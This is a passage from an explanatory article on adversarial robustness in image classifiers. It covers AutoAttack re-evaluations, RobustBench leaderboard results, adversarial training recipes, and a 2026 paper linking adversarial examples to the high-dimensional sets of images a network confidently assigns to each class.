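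| PGD, 100 steps | 67.84% | 79.20% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 61.69% | 73.46% |

The original method's inventors had reported 68.7% robust accuracy for their own network. Croce and Hein tested that network and found 36.45% under AutoAttack.

Nearly half of the reported robustness came from testing with an untargeted attack that used the wrong loss. APGD with cross-entropy left 71.40% accuracy, while Square Attack left 66.88%, so the black-box attack was more effective than a white-box one. Switching the loss from cross-entropy to DLR reduced accuracy to 49.40%, and targeting nine wrong classes in turn reduced it to 37.54%.

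Jiang and colleagues tested the synthesiser version against only two attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. AutoAttack came out in the same month as their paper. They checked for gradient masking only on other classifiers, so those checks don't rule it out in this one. If AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to about 25 points below the Carlini-Wagner result, as the original method's figures suggest, it would be about 48%. This is a rough guess because the networks differ, but 80.87% should not count as a record.

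### The most robust classifiers today

The CIFAR-10 record in Bunzel's July 2026 survey of RobustBench is the 75.28% mentioned earlier. On ImageNet, the most robust classifier has 62.12% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 78.80% clean accuracy. Both classifiers use MeanSparse, which makes a trained network's internal features sparser. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so newer classifiers may be missing.

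According to Huang and colleagues, all competitive models on RobustBench rely on adversarial training. The leading CIFAR-10 recipe they describe uses ten PGD steps per image, up to 50 million images from a diffusion model, and TRADES, a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy. Their best CIFAR-10 network adds guidance from the diffusion model's internal features and reaches 95.13% accuracy on clean images and 72.03% under AutoAttack. None of the methods they compare uses a learned attacker.

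Their results also provide a better baseline for the learned attackers of 2020. They report a 34-layer wide ResNet, the type of network Jiang and colleagues used, trained with PGD and no generated images. It has 84.62% clean accuracy and 55.27% under AutoAttack. The two-step synthesiser had 85.35% clean accuracy and 52.12% under 100-step PGD, which is usually a weaker test than AutoAttack. The synthesiser's lead over PGD training in 2020 was therefore probably due in part to a weak baseline. Training recipes have improved since then, and a synthesiser might benefit from the same improvements.

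### Adversarial examples as exponential misalignment

Even the best of these classifiers fails on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under changes that people barely notice. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published in March, argue that the cause is the enormous range of images that a network confidently assigns to each class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for class c:

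$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x) > 0.9\}$$

D is the number of pixel values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is 90% confident that the image shows, for example, a cat. They then estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

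Each λ is the variance in one direction. Three directions with equal variance give a dimension of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction.

Real CIFAR-10 images of one class have a dimension of about 10. The set of images that an ordinary network assigns to that class has a dimension of about 3,060, so it extends in almost every direction. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. If the images that the network calls cats nearly fill the space of images, every photograph of a dog is close to one of them.

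If the argument is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks. The sets for the most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, images that started as noise turned into recognisable horses, dogs and deer. With ordinary networks, the images still looked like noise.

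The measurement method may account for part of this pattern. The samples start as random noise, which varies in every direction. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples stay almost as varied as the noise, so a fragile network will tend to have a high measured dimension. The evidence is also correlational, since none of the networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension.

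If the argument is right, training on generated failures cannot work by covering them one at a time. A set of failures with 250 dimensions has about 10⁷⁵ combinations of "high" and "low" values along its directions. Dunn and colleagues generated 2.4 million examples over thirty rounds of retraining, and new synthesisers still produced more failures. Retraining therefore has to change how the classifier treats images unlike any in the cache. This is possible, because PGD training also uses a finite number of examples and produces robust networks with much smaller sets of failures.

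The sampling method could also test a retrained classifier. A developer can start from random noise, follow the gradient until the classifier is 90% confident in the target class, and measure how far the image has moved. If the distance is no greater than before retraining and the result still looks like noise, the classifier has probably learned to handle the synthesiser's examples without learning much more about what the class looks like.
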